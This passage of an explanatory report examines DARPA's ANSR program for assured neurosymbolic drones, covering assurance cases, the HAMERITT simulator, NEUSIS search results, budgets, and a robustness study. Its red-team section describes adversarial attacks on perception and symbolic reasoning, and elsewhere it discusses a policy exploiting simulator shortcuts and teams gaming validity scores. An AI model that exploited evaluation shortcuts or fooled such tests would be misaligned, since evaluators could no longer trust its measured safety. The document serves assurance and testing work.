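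A useful contract therefore has to limit runs of errors, for example by allowing no more than four consecutive misses. Engineers should also count their evidence by encounter rather than by frame, because a thousand frames of the same man with the same umbrella are closer to one test than to a thousand. To show with 95% confidence that the network loses a pedestrian for five frames in a row in fewer than one encounter in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 separate encounters without such a failure, and those encounters would have to resemble the ones in the real mission.

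Adding a second network may not help much if it was trained on the same pictures, since the umbrella could fool both. A symbolic rule that people don't vanish in the middle of a street could let the planner keep track of a pedestrian through a long run of misses, but only if the network has detected the person at least once.

### The assured region and the remaining risk

For the drone, part of the assurance case might look like this:

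| Claim | Evidence | Remaining assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The planner never chooses a move that enters the keep-out zone | Model checking | The wind stays within the modelled limits, and the drone runs the tree that engineers verified |
| The distance estimate is never more than 3 metres too high | Test flights | Conditions on the mission resemble those in the tests |
| Small changes in brightness don't hide a pedestrian in the test images | A neural-network verifier | The labels are right, and neither the verifier nor rounding has caused an error |
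| The drone never misses a pedestrian in five consecutive frames | Recorded encounters | The encounters are varied enough, and "pedestrian" has its intended meaning |

The last assumption needs separate evidence. A proof about the planner would not reveal a reasoning shortcut, because the planner handles the symbol the same way whatever it stands for.

The assured region is the set of conditions in which all these claims hold. DARPA wants it to be as large as possible, and the assurance teams may change either the specification or the hybrid system to enlarge it. The ACAS Xu experiment shows that the assured region's size is limited both because the statements about the next advice stop being true outside a small region and because the model checker runs out of time even where they might still hold.

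Outside the assured region, operators need an estimate of the risk they are accepting. Suppose 90% of flights stay inside the region, and engineers simulate 300 of the flights that leave it and see no violations. If the simulator is realistic, the violation rate for such flights is at most about 1%, at 95% confidence. Because they make up 10% of all flights, they add at most about 10% × 1%, or 0.1%, to the risk of an average flight.

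The proof inside the region may also fail if one of its assumptions is false. Suppose the perception system breaks its contract on 0.5% of flights and, in the worst case, every breach leads to a violation. The total risk is then up to about 0.6%. Enlarging the assured region from 90% to 99% of flights would reduce this only to about 0.5%, because most of the risk comes from broken contracts. Halving the rate of broken contracts would reduce it to 0.35% with the region still at 90%.

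## What mission must the systems fly, and how is success measured?

For ANSR, DARPA chose a military surveillance mission over a crowded city. A figure such as "90% of flights stay inside the assured region" means little without a defined mission.

Soldiers currently scout an area by going there themselves or by remotely steering a drone that only sends back video. The operator has to tell adversaries from non-combatants, work out what the adversaries are doing, choose where to look next, and keep the drone safe and hard to notice. In the ANSR mission, a soldier marks an area and the drone does all of this unaided. As it flies, it builds a common operating picture, which is a shared, updated account of the people, vehicles, terrain and threats in the area. DARPA wants this picture to distinguish friendly, hostile and neutral parties and to mark dangerous and safe corridors. It may also have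 to include where people are heading, what they are capable of and what they intend.

Some of these entries are much harder to check than others. An evaluator can compare a truck's reported position with its true one, but two men standing on a corner can look identical on video when only one is a lookout. In a simulation, the evaluator knows which man is the lookout because the scenario's designer decided it. A good score then shows that the drone can identify lookouts who behave as the designer assumed, but real lookouts may behave differently.

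### The effects payload

DARPA's planned drone also carries an "effects payload", meant to shorten the time between detecting something and acting on it. In military usage, an effect can be an explosion or something milder, such as radio jamming, and DARPA's description does not specify which. A human "on-the-loop" gates the payload's use. This wording is ambiguous because "on the loop" usually describes a supervisor who can stop a machine, while "gates" suggests that the payload cannot be used until the person approves.

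DARPA concludes that such a drone needs strong guarantees of collision avoidance and mission performance. The payload arguably needs a more specific guarantee, because the person at the gate relies on the drone's labels. Suppose an area contains 1,000 people, five of them fighters, and the drone labels fighters and bystanders correctly 95% of the time. It will flag about five fighters and 50 bystanders, so more than nine in ten of those flagged are bystanders. An assurance case for this drone would need a claim about false flags and another about whether the operator gets enough evidence to catch them.

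The planned mission metrics include the human effort required and the time from sensor to effect. Both improve if the operator spends less time checking, so the metrics could discourage checking.

### From separate threads to a whole mission

DARPA planned to start with parts of the mission and remove the simplifying assumptions later:

| Stage | What the system has to do | What the test assumes |
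|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, thread 1 | Choose safe, assured manoeuvres | Perfect perception |
| Phase 1, thread 2 | Recognize activities and understand the situation | A human guides the drone safely |
| Phase 1, thread 3 | Build and analyse the common operating picture | Perfect perception and human-guided manoeuvres |
| Phase 2 | Fly the whole surveillance mission | Neither |
| Phase 3 | Fly the whole mission in live exercises at military sites | Neither |

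Separate threads make it easier to trace a fault, but they hide errors that pass from one part to another. How much they hide depends on how the simulator implements the assumptions.

The simulator is HAMERITT (Hybrid AI Mission Environment for Rapid Training and Testing), which STR developed with Microsoft. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes a release that the teams used for an interim Phase 1 evaluation. The release supported two threads, manoeuvre and perception.

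In the manoeuvre thread, HAMERITT reports a target's true location whenever the target is in the frame of at least one of the drone's cameras. In the perception thread, a planning program prepares collision-free flight paths in advance that include a look at each target. Suppose one team's planner gets the target into frame on 90% of missions, and another team's network recognizes 90% of the targets on the prepared paths. A drone combining the two could succeed on far fewer than 81% of missions, the product of the two rates, because the planner's successes may include missions where the car appeared tiny at the edge of the picture, while the network may have been tested on much better views.

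### Inside HAMERITT

Keno and colleagues built HAMERITT because existing drone simulators supplied sensor data without the symbolic context that hybrid systems use. It has these main parts:

- **A scenario generator** writes two files. The mission file contains the objective, the constraints, prior beliefs about where the targets are, and descriptions of their surroundings. The simulation file sets the paths of everything that moves, along with the weather, the drone's sensors and any disturbances.
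- **Microsoft's flight simulator**, which extends the older AirSim simulator, produces the scene and the drone's motion using the Unreal game engine.
- **A development kit** connects each team's software to the simulated drone. It supplies camera images, depth maps and motion estimates alongside the symbolic information, and includes ordinary navigation software.
- **A pipeline for the common operating picture** will combine the output of the perception and manoeuvre software and pass it to tak.gov, a mapping system that military and civilian agencies already use.

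STR's *HAMERITT* page presents the simulator as a tool for search and rescue, emergency management and law enforcement. The missions in the paper are likewise searches and pursuits, with no effects payload.

The generator makes two classes of scenario. In an area search, the drone looks for an entity of interest, such as a particular car, within one or more regions. In a route search, it looks along a road and a band on either side. There are also short pursuit scenes, including one in which two pedestrians chase a red car and the drone has to keep the car in view as it drives away.

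The mission file can contain four kinds of symbolic information:

| Information | What it specifies | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Area of interest | Where the target should be, optionally with an earliest and latest time | Soft: the drone may fly outside it |
| Area priors | The probability that each part of the area contains the target | Soft: a guide for planning the search |
| Keep-out zone | A polygon that the drone's path must not cross, optionally during a set period | Hard: crossing it is a violation |
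| Scene description | How the target relates to nearby objects | A clue for telling the target from lookalikes |

Priors show what the assumption of perfect perception hides. Suppose an area has four quarters, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The drone sweeps the first quarter and finds nothing. If its perception is perfect and the sweep covers everything, the car isn't there and the drone never needs to return. If it would have detected the car only 40% of the time, perhaps because of trees, Bayes' rule gives

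P(car in first quarter | not detected) = (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6) ≈ 0.29

The second quarter is now the most likely place, at 36%, but the first is still more likely than the other two. A good planner would therefore plan to return to the first, which requires an accurate figure for its own detection rate. Teams can't develop this kind of planning in a thread where detection never fails.

Scene descriptions use a short list of operators. One entry places a white, single-door garage to the right of the target car, meaning the car's own right, whatever the drone's viewpoint. If the car faces south and the garage is to its west, the garage is on the car's right but appears to the left of the car in an aerial picture with north at the top. The perception system therefore has to work out which way the car is facing, which can be difficult from directly above.

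The published definition of one operator, "in front of", is ambiguous. Angles increase counterclockwise from the way the target faces, so 90 degrees is left and 270 is right, as expected. But "in front of" is 180 degrees, which would put the object directly behind the car. This may be an error in the paper, or the phrase may mean that the car is in front of the object. Either way, a team that assumed the ordinary meaning could build a reasoner that applies its rule correctly but picks the wrong car.

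### A route search with closed streets

In one scenario in the paper, the drone has to find two cars driving through a neighbourhood. The mission file gives the route as a chain of straight segments with a search band around it. It also contains two keep-out zones, one covering a north–south street and the other a west–east street. Each zone applies only while the cars are due to drive along that part of their paths, so the drone can't follow them there and has to find them earlier or later, or from outside the zone.

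This makes the safety rule depend on time as well as position. In a made-up example, a street is 200 metres long and the drone enters it 25 seconds before it closes. At 10 metres per second, the drone leaves with five seconds to spare. If a headwind slows it to 7 metres per second, it stays inside for almost four seconds after the zone takes effect. A proof that the planner respects the zone would therefore need a lower limit on the drone's speed in wind. Engineers could avoid the problem by treating the street as closed for the whole flight. That would make the proof easier, but the drone might lose its best view of the cars.

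Street closures may also reveal where the targets are, because STR's generator uses the cars' known paths to decide which streets to close and when. If closed streets in the training scenarios usually contain a target, a policy could learn to wait beside any closed street. It would then score well in the simulator but badly in a city where streets close for unrelated reasons. The evaluators could test for this by closing streets that no target uses. Keno and colleagues do not report whether the generator does so.

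For the first evaluation, HAMERITT supplied more than 9,000 variations of area and route searches. They differ in the drone's position, altitude and path, the weather (such as snow, rain, dust, fog and wind), foliage and camera noise. Snow is particularly difficult because it can hide a car's colour, which may be part of the target's description.

All these variations take place in one suburban neighbourhood. *NEUSIS* (2024), which tests a search drone there, gives the neighbourhood's size as 500 by 500 metres and describes a mission with four entities of interest spread over three search areas. Thousands of variations of one neighbourhood can provide good evidence about the effects of snow or camera noise, but little about performance in unfamiliar cities. STR planned to move to a denser city and to add tasks in which the drone follows, tracks or avoids something. It also planned to model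 the drone's flight more accurately before the live tests.

### A tenfold improvement over what?

DARPA's two general targets were an order-of-magnitude improvement over current baselines and a performance loss of less than 5% when evaluators vary the scenes.

The baseline is a remotely piloted drone with the best machine learning available, trained on synthetic data and recordings from exercises. DARPA nicknamed it the "SOTA COPter", from "state of the art" and "common operating picture". DARPA projected that the drone would recognize 60% of objects in images and video, given a moderate amount of training data. It assumed the drone would recognize 30–40% of activities or less, based on 2020 results from ActivityNet, a video-recognition benchmark. DARPA's accuracy measure covers classifying objects, locating them and recognizing activities from a defined set.

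A 60% accuracy can't increase tenfold. One sensible reading is that the hybrid system should make a tenth as many errors:

| Task | Assumed baseline accuracy | Baseline errors | A tenth of those errors | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 60% | 40% | 4% | 96% |
| Activity recognition | 30–40% | 60–70% | 6–7% | 93–94% |

For the human effort required, the target could simply mean six minutes of an operator's attention instead of an hour.

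Meeting the target would be a large gain in mission performance, but it would be weak evidence for DARPA's hypothesis. A person flies the baseline drone, which uses machine learning from 2022. An ANSR drone could beat it because of a newer neural network or the information in the mission file, even if the symbolic reasoning contributed nothing. A fairer test would compare the hybrid drone with an end-to-end network of the same generation that receives the same maps, priors and scene descriptions. Another could test the hybrid drone with its reasoner switched off. DARPA left the choice of baselines to the Applied Physics Laboratory, so the laboratory could add these comparisons.

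### The 5% limit

The second target is robustness. Evaluators vary the movement and types of people and vehicles in the training scenes, then measure how much performance drops. These variations are closer to what a drone will meet in a new city than the tiny pixel changes that neural-network verifiers usually cover.

A small loss in performance can be misleading, so it has to be read together with the level of performance. Suppose one drone finds 95% of targets in familiar scenes and 89% in varied ones, while another finds 50% and 49%. The first drone misses the goal for performance loss and the second meets it easily, although the first finds far more targets in both conditions.

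An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. If 4% of the varied scenes contain motorcycles, and a drone fails completely in those but performs as usual in the rest, its average loss is 4%, which meets the target. For a safety claim, the results for each kind of variation matter more than the average.

Measuring a 5% loss also takes many flights. Suppose a drone's true success rate is 90% in both familiar and varied scenes, and evaluators fly 100 missions of each kind. The difference they measure has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points, larger than the loss they are looking for. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes about 1,700 missions of each kind. Evaluators can run that many in a simulator, but almost certainly not in a live exercise.

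Neither target measures the strength of the safety evidence. DARPA listed "assurance validity" as a separate technology metric for Phase 2 and assigned the Applied Physics Laboratory to test it.

### The red team

The laboratory had few established methods to borrow. Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, found a need for testing frameworks designed for neurosymbolic systems. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* notes that researchers had made many claims about the trustworthiness of these systems without a full empirical study of several aspects of assurance.

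DARPA asked the laboratory to build a test harness that includes adversarial AI, meaning software that generates attacks. The attacks must cover the full range of likely mission conditions and suit hybrid systems as well as the networks inside them. A printed pattern that fools the network would work on any drone with a camera. An attack on the symbolic side might leave all of the network's labels correct. For example, the red team could park a second car of the same model with another white garage to its right, so the scene description fits both cars.

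An attack can prove different things depending on the kind of claim it targets. Suppose a team claims that its drone never enters a keep-out zone in winds below 20 kilometres an hour. A single flight that enters the zone in a 15-kilometre-an-hour wind refutes the claim, however long the red team searched for it. If 10,000 attempts to make the drone enter the zone fail, the claim becomes more credible, but a better attack might still succeed.

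Now suppose the claim is that the drone enters the zone on at most one mission in 1,000. One successful attack doesn't refute this, because the red team deliberately looked for unusual conditions. To test the claim, evaluators need missions drawn at random in the proportions expected in real use. A single score for assurance validity would obscure the difference between finding a violation through adversarial search and estimating the violation rate through random sampling.

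A simulator also records the true position of every object, so the red team can directly test the assumptions behind a proof. If a perception contract limits the error in a distance estimate to 3 metres, an error of 4 metres shows that the proof's assumption is false, even if the flight ends safely because the wind was light. A test that counts only collisions and zone violations would not detect this error.

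Teams could also protect their validity score by claiming very little. A claim restricted to calm, clear days over an empty street may survive every attack and still be useless for the mission. Evaluators therefore have to report how much of the expected mission the claims cover, as well as how many survive.

When DARPA announced the teams, it assigned the laboratory both to test the technology and to demonstrate its value to military missions. These tasks fit together awkwardly because a demonstration needs conditions in which the drone succeeds, while a red team has to look for conditions in which it fails, though an organization can do both honestly.

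The live exercises in Phase 3 will be harder to score because evaluators will need their own record of where every person and vehicle was, and they will have far fewer flights to compare. DARPA planned to add after-action reviews and feedback from soldiers, who can judge whether the operating picture is useful and whether they understand the drone's behaviour. But a soldier who has watched a few good flights may trust the drone more than the evidence justifies.

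## How well have the systems performed, and how far has the program got?

The fullest public mission result from ANSR appears to come from Monash University, one of the algorithm teams. *NEUSIS* describes a complete search drone that the Monash team built with ANSR funding and flew in the HAMERITT simulator. The drone found about 62% of its target cars, compared with 30% for a simpler system. Symbolic reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement, and the test did not measure safety.

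### How NEUSIS searches

The drone starts with a set of search areas, the probability that each area contains the target, and a short description of each entity of interest, such as "red SUV". It carries a colour camera, a depth camera that measures the distance to whatever each pixel shows, and GPS.

The perception component is called GRiD. A language model writes a short Python program that breaks the request into steps, and neural networks or ordinary software carry them out. For "red SUV", the steps could be:

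1. Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects matching a text description, draws a box around each car.
2. EfficientSAM, another network, marks which pixels in the box belong to the car.
3. Classifiers built on CLIP, a network that links pictures with text, judge the car's colour and type.
4. A conventional tracking algorithm matches the car with the same car in earlier frames.
5. Geometry software uses the depth readings to turn the marked pixels into points in space, then averages the points to locate the car.

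To save computing time, NEUSIS stores each program and reuses it for similar requests. Storing the programs could also help with assurance, because engineers could review them before a flight, but the Monash researchers present it only as a way to save resources.

GRiD passes its detections to a world model, a running record of the cars the drone has seen and where they probably are. The world model discards physically impossible detections, such as a car high above the ground or inside a wall. It then uses Bayesian filtering to combine repeated sightings of the same car, giving more weight to more certain measurements.

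Suppose a distant sighting puts a car 100 metres along a street, with a standard deviation of 4 metres, and a closer one puts it at 106 metres, with a standard deviation of 2. Their simple average is 103 metres. A standard Bayesian filter divides each measurement by its squared standard deviation before averaging:

(100/4² + 106/2²) / (1/4² + 1/2²) = 104.8 metres

The standard deviation of the combined estimate is about 1.8 metres, smaller than that of either sighting. The world model also updates the probabilities of each colour and type, and reports a car once the probability that it matches a description is high enough. Errors that persist from frame to frame distort these probabilities too. If evening light makes an orange car look red in every frame, more frames raise the probability that the model assigns to red.

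The planner, SNaC, first decides which areas to search and for how long. It treats this as a constraint optimization problem, in which a solver looks for the best plan within fixed limits such as the time available. In a made-up example, area A has a 50% chance of containing a target and takes 40 seconds to reach and 200 to search. Areas B and C have chances of 35% and 30%, and each takes 20 seconds to reach and 100 to search. Searching A, the most likely area, takes 240 seconds in total and finds 0.5 targets on average, while searching both B and C takes the same time and finds 0.65.

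SNaC then plans a route to the chosen area. It builds a graph that links points if the drone can fly straight between them without hitting an obstacle or crossing a keep-out zone. It then uses A*, a standard path-search algorithm, to find the shortest route. Inside the area, the drone repeatedly flies to the nearest grid point it hasn't visited. When it finishes, the world model updates the probabilities and the solver picks the next area.

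### The test and its scores

Each mission took place in HAMERITT's 500-by-500-metre suburban neighbourhood and lasted at most five minutes. Each target was a sedan or an SUV in one of eight colours. Its description fitted only one car inside the search areas, but similar cars could be parked outside them as decoys.

A report counted as correct if it placed the target within 5 metres of its true position. The success rate is the share of targets with at least one correct report, averaged over the missions. Since 5 metres is roughly the length of a car, a drone that picked the car parked beside the target could get credit.

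The baseline used YOLO-World, a network that finds objects from text descriptions, and Fields2Cover, a symbolic planner originally written for farm vehicles, which sweeps an area in parallel strips. The Monash researchers say that these components were originally selected for ANSR. They also tested mixtures of the two systems:

| Planner | Perception | World model | Success rate | Offline F1 | Online F1 |
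|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields2Cover | YOLO-World | No | 29.58% | 4.40 | 11.40 |
| SNaC | YOLO-World | No | 31.67% | 6.17 | 8.24 |
| Fields2Cover | GRiD | No | 36.17% | 24.44 | 29.07 |
| Fields2Cover | GRiD | Yes | 36.32% | 30.56 | 40.15 |
| SNaC | GRiD | No | 40.27% | 41.27 | 50.29 |
| SNaC | GRiD | Yes | 61.82% | 52.07 | 54.12 |

F1 combines precision, the share of reports that are correct, with recall, the share of targets that the drone reports correctly:

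F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Online F1 rates the drone's reports frame by frame, while offline F1 rates its final report, which lists its best detection of each target.

The baseline's success rate was almost half that of NEUSIS, but its offline F1 was less than a tenth, because false reports barely lower the success rate. If a drone looking for four cars sends 40 reports, and two of them correctly locate two different targets, its success rate is 50%, but its precision is 5%, which gives an F1 of 9. YOLO-World behaved somewhat like this, producing many reports far from any target.

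NEUSIS's final reports were still unreliable, with precision of about 60% and recall of about 48%. Roughly four in ten entries were wrong, and the drone failed to report more than half the targets correctly. The 62% success rate is higher, probably because it also counts targets that the drone located correctly at some point but got wrong in the final report. An operator deciding whether to use an effects payload would care more about precision than about the success rate.

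Search times are hard to compare because each system's average includes only the targets it found, so the averages come from different sets of missions. NEUSIS seems faster on the fourth target, which it found after an average of 135 seconds, compared with 256 for the baseline. But it found its third target after an average of 139 seconds, which would be impossible if both of its averages covered the same missions. The average for the fourth target includes only missions where the drone had already found three, and those were probably easier. The Monash researchers say that search times are meaningful only between systems with equal success rates.

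### Where the improvement came from

Replacing only the planner raised the success rate by 2 percentage points, replacing only the perception component raised it by 7, and replacing both raised it by 11. Adding the world model to that combination raised it by another 22 points, two-thirds of the total improvement. With the Fields2Cover planner, the world model made almost no difference to the success rate.

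The researchers attribute this to SNaC's routes showing the drone each car from more directions, which gives the world model better evidence to combine. This is plausible, but the scores for SNaC and GRiD without the world model exactly match those of a version that also lacked the tracking algorithm. The last step therefore added both, and the 22 points measure their combined effect.

Another experiment shows that Bayesian filtering contributed little to this gain. A world model that only applied its physical rules, without combining sightings, succeeded 59.78% of the time. The success rate was 58.33% when sightings were combined by simple averaging and 61.82% with Bayesian filtering. The filter made more difference to the frame-by-frame reports, where online F1 was about 10 points higher than with simple averaging.

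So most of the late gain in success came from some mixture of rules about where a car can be, tracking, and how the world model selects what to report. If that holds up, it is decent evidence that simple symbolic knowledge can improve mission performance. However, the version with only physical rules had a lower online F1 than the version with no world model (42.57 against 50.29), even though it found many more targets, and the paper does not explain why.

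The researchers also added the parts of GRiD and the world model one at a time, starting from a version with older neural networks:

| Change | Offline F1 before | Offline F1 after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the car from all its pixels instead of the centre of its box | 5.39 | 25.28 | 19.89 |
| Use newer vision networks | 25.28 | 30.73 | 5.45 |
| Train the colour and type classifiers | 30.73 | 41.27 | 10.54 |
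| Add the world model | 41.27 | 49.29 | 8.02 |
| Add the tracking algorithm | 49.29 | 52.07 | 2.78 |

The largest gain came from better geometry. If a tree trunk hides the middle of a car, the depth camera's reading at the centre of the bounding box is the distance to the trunk. Averaging over the car's own pixels largely avoids this error. Newer networks and trained classifiers added another 16 points. The world model and the tracker together added about 11, or 23% of the total, although these shares might have differed if the researchers had added the parts in another order.

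This makes the comparison with the baseline less impressive. YOLO-World doesn't mark the pixels that belong to a car, so the researchers located its detections from the centre of the box, the method that did badly in the table. With that method and older networks, GRiD had an offline F1 of 5.39, slightly below YOLO-World's 6.17 with the same planner. Its online F1 was much better, at 30.08 against 8.24, so GRiD had other advantages. But adding EfficientSAM to YOLO-World might have closed much of the gap in offline F1, and nobody tested that combination.

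The case for symbolic planning is stronger, because explicit use of the mission's background knowledge more than doubled the share of targets found, with no change in perception. To test the planner alone, the researchers replaced GRiD with perfect perception that reported any target within 25 metres of the drone. A drone that visited the search areas in random order found 20.83% of the targets. Choosing areas according to the probabilities in the mission file raised this to 43.75%, and the constraint solver raised it to 53.45%. The new method of sweeping each area added only one more percentage point.

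The full system had a success rate of 61.82%, compared with 54.51% for the complete planner with perfect perception. These rates are not directly comparable, because the perfect perception was limited to 25 metres, while GRiD could presumably recognize some cars farther away.

### How far the result extends

The baseline also combined a neural detector with a symbolic planner, so both drones were hybrid systems. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether a hybrid drone outperforms an end-to-end network. The paper argues that large end-to-end models are hard to interpret and generalize poorly, but its experiments do not include one.

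The paper also does not give the number of missions or any margins of error. If each system had searched for 100 targets independently, the 22-point gain from the last step would have a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so it would probably be real. With 30 targets, the margin would be about 25 points, and chance could explain the whole gain. Differences of two or three points, such as the one between Bayesian filtering and simple averaging, would be too small to trust in either case.

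NEUSIS's world model began with the simulator's true map of fixed objects, which a drone over an unfamiliar city would lack. The researchers acknowledge that the system relies on accurate positions, maps and depth data. GPS errors of several metres are common between tall buildings, and an error of 6 metres could cause a report that identifies the right car to be marked wrong. An outdated map could do more damage. If a homeowner has replaced a garden wall with a parking space, the rule against cars inside walls will discard every sighting of a car parked there, however clearly the network detects it.

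The experiments provide little evidence about robustness. The neighbourhood can include snow, fog and darkness, but the researchers did not publish separate scores for each condition or measure how much performance fell as conditions changed. Their results therefore can't show whether NEUSIS meets DARPA's 5% limit on lost performance. DARPA's other general goal was a tenfold improvement. NEUSIS cut the share of missed targets from 70% to 38%, while a tenfold reduction would have brought it down to 7%. This comparison is rough because DARPA planned to use a drone with a human pilot as the baseline.

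SNaC plans its paths around obstacles and keep-out zones, but the researchers gave no evidence that it flies safely. They did not report how often the drone entered a zone or hit something, and they did not prove that the planner's code always avoids the zones or that the simulated drone stays close enough to its planned path. The published success rate would count a run as a full success even if the drone crossed a keep-out zone before finding the car.

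### Results since 2024

NEUSIS still appears to be the only system with a published score for complete search missions in HAMERITT. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey of drones that use language models, describes NEUSIS's design as an example of target search but does not report an independent repeat of the test. Neither Monash nor any other ANSR team appears to have published a successor in 2025 or 2026.

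The later papers that acknowledge ANSR are mostly about components. Yalcinkaya and colleagues published their proof about automata embeddings in 2025, and the 2026 competition for neural-network verifiers lists the program among its funders. These are technical advances, but none involved measuring a drone's performance on a surveillance mission.

SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* describes TrinityNS as still in development and gives no mission results. The accuracy figures in Jha's slides are for recognizing partly hidden objects in images. STR describes the simulator but gives no scores for the teams that used it.

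Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, a project page on a closely related subject, lists the claimed advantages of neurosymbolic AI, including less engineering effort, easier verification, better performance and greater safety, but states that these claims "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples". The page is undated, so this may describe the field when the project began. Nothing published about ANSR since then clearly refutes it, because NEUSIS tested performance in one neighbourhood and Vanderbilt's own proofs cover small models.

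### Schedule and money

DARPA's planning dates put the start of the program in January 2023, but it announced the teams only that September. The Monash award number contains "23", which in federal numbering indicates an award made in fiscal year 2023, so the award dates from September 30, 2023 at the latest. If DARPA kept the planned length of each phase, the true end dates probably lie between these two calendars:

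| Phase | End date, counting from January 5, 2023 | End date, counting from September 25, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (18 months) | Early July 2024 | Late March 2025 |
| 2 (15 months) | Early October 2025 | Late June 2026 |
| 3 (15 months) | Early January 2027 | Late September 2027 |

On either calendar, the program would be in Phase 3 in early October 2026. The later calendar fits the public record somewhat better, since STR's September 2024 paper still described an interim Phase 1 evaluation.

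The budget makes it less certain that Phase 3 went ahead as planned. Of the roughly $47 million that Forecast International lists for fiscal years 2023 to 2026, only $4 million is for 2026. That fiscal year began in October 2025, around the earliest date Phase 3 could have started. The $4 million comes from budget estimates published in June 2025, so it is planned rather than actual Pentagon spending.

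The budget line that funded DARPA's work on "hybrid neuro-symbolic AI for trustworthy autonomy", almost certainly a reference to ANSR, fell from about $365 million in 2025 to a request for nothing in 2026, according to HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology*, an unofficial summary of defence budget data. But DARPA was moving many projects from this line to new ones, so the zero does not mean that it cancelled them.

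But moving a project between accounts shouldn't change its total cost. Forecast International found $4 million budgeted for ANSR after the move, so either more of the program's money is in another budget line or DARPA planned to spend 79% less than in 2025. A cut could mean that the program was near its end or had money left over from earlier years, or that DARPA had dropped some teams after Phase 2 or reduced the live exercise. The dollar amounts don't show which explanation is right or which milestones the teams met.

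DARPA's newer CLARA program does not show that ANSR has finished either, because CLARA is not simply the next stage of development for a finished ANSR drone. Grosof describes CLARA as exploratory work on new foundations and places it in the Pentagon's category for basic research. The budget line that had funded hybrid AI was for applied research, which is closer to use.

### The live exercise and the independent evaluation

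The public record supports the early steps in DARPA's plan much better than the later ones:

| Planned step | Public evidence that it happened |
|---|---|
| Select the teams | DARPA announced them in September 2023 |
| Supply a simulator | STR released one, and the teams used it for an interim Phase 1 evaluation |
| Combine perception and planning on a search mission | Monash did this in simulation with NEUSIS |
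| Assure the whole surveillance mission in Phase 2 | None known |
| Hold a live exercise at a military site in Phase 3 | None known |
| Have the Applied Physics Laboratory test the teams' claims | An interim evaluation took place, but no public report of the laboratory's findings is known |

DARPA's program page sets out the hypothesis and the goals but does not mention a completed phase, a flight or a test score. The status of the live exercise is unknown, and these omissions don't establish that it failed or never took place. DARPA may have kept the results private, as military agencies often do, and on the later calendar the teams would still have almost a year to fly.

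The missing evaluation matters more than the missing flight, because without the laboratory's findings, outsiders have only the teams' own scores for their systems. A live demonstration could show that a hybrid drone works outside a simulator, but a few successful flights would reveal little about rare failures.

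## Are neurosymbolic systems more robust than purely neural ones?

NEUSIS outscored another hybrid drone, so its results can't show whether symbolic reasoning makes a system more robust than a purely neural one. To test that, researchers have to give both systems the same perception network and change only how its output is processed. Luke Richards and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory did this for six tasks in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, which ANSR did not fund. The hybrids resisted attack better on the two tasks that involved adding or counting. Attacks did more damage to the hybrids on three other tasks and ruined both kinds of system on the last.

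### One network, two ways to reason

The neural version uses extra trained layers to turn the network's output into an answer, while the hybrid version uses a Scallop program that works from the k most probable proofs. If the task is to add the digits in several handwritten pictures, the neural version has to learn both reading and addition from examples. The hybrid only has to learn to read, because a person has written the addition into the program. In both cases, the training labels give only the sum, not the individual digits.

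The main measure of robustness is the adversarial success rate, the fraction of a model's accuracy that an attack destroys. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the rate is (80 − 20)/80, or 75%. The simulated attacker has full access to the system, including the symbolic program, and changes the pixels in many small steps to push the system towards a wrong answer. In the digit tasks, it can change each pixel by up to 0.03, about 3% of the range from black to white. The corruption success rate applies the same formula to unintended damage, such as fog, rotation or motion blur.

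Richards and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, about 90 of them are right. The researchers grouped answers by confidence and reported the average and largest gaps between a group's confidence and its accuracy. For a speech task, they measured parity between users, the difference in accuracy between speakers from groups with many training recordings and those from groups with few.

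### Adding and counting

In the first task, the system adds the digits in two, three or five pictures. In the second, it counts how many of the pictures show a 3 or a 4. These are the results with k = 3:

| Task | Neural accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Adversarial success, neural | Adversarial success, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 digits | 98.4% | 98.6% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| Add 3 digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6% |
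| Add 5 digits | 28.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% | 10.4% |
| Count 3s and 4s in 2 pictures | 99.4% | 99.3% | 5.4% | 3.2% |
| Count 3s and 4s in 3 pictures | 98.8% | 98.7% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Count 3s and 4s in 5 pictures | 97.5% | 98.1% | 31.4% | 9.0% |

The gap is largest for the sum of five digits, but that result is little evidence about robustness, because the neural version mostly failed to learn the task even without an attacker and so had little accuracy to lose. It had to learn 46 possible sums from examples, with hardly any examples of the extreme ones. Only one of the 100,000 combinations of five digits, for instance, adds up to 0.

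Counting in five pictures is a fairer test because the two versions were almost equally accurate to begin with. Under attack, the neural version was right about 67% of the time and the hybrid about 89%. Accidental corruption reduced the neural version's accuracy by 28% and the hybrid's by 15%.

Richards and colleagues attribute the difference to the weakness of learned arithmetic, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose an attack on the hybrid works only by making the network misread a digit, and each picture adds an independent chance of this. The hybrid's rate of 3.2% for two pictures then implies about 1.6% per picture and about 8% for five, close to the measured 9.0%. For the neural version, the same calculation starts from 5.4% and predicts 13% for five pictures, but the measured rate was 31.4%. The excess probably came from the trained layers that do the counting, which the hybrid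 doesn't have.

A test on written logic problems gave a similar result. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) compared ordinary language models with LINC, a method in which a language model translates the problem into formal logic and a theorem prover solves it. When the researchers altered the problems to contradict familiar facts, LINC's accuracy changed by less than 5 percentage points with every language model they tried. The accuracy of the purely neural methods generally changed by more than 10 points, though one of them, which asks the model to reason step by step, was also robust with three of the five language models. However, a method that is often wrong on both versions of the problems would also show little change in accuracy.

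### Recognizing things by their attributes

In the other tasks, the program doesn't calculate anything. It mostly works out what something is from a list of its attributes, and here the hybrids did worse:

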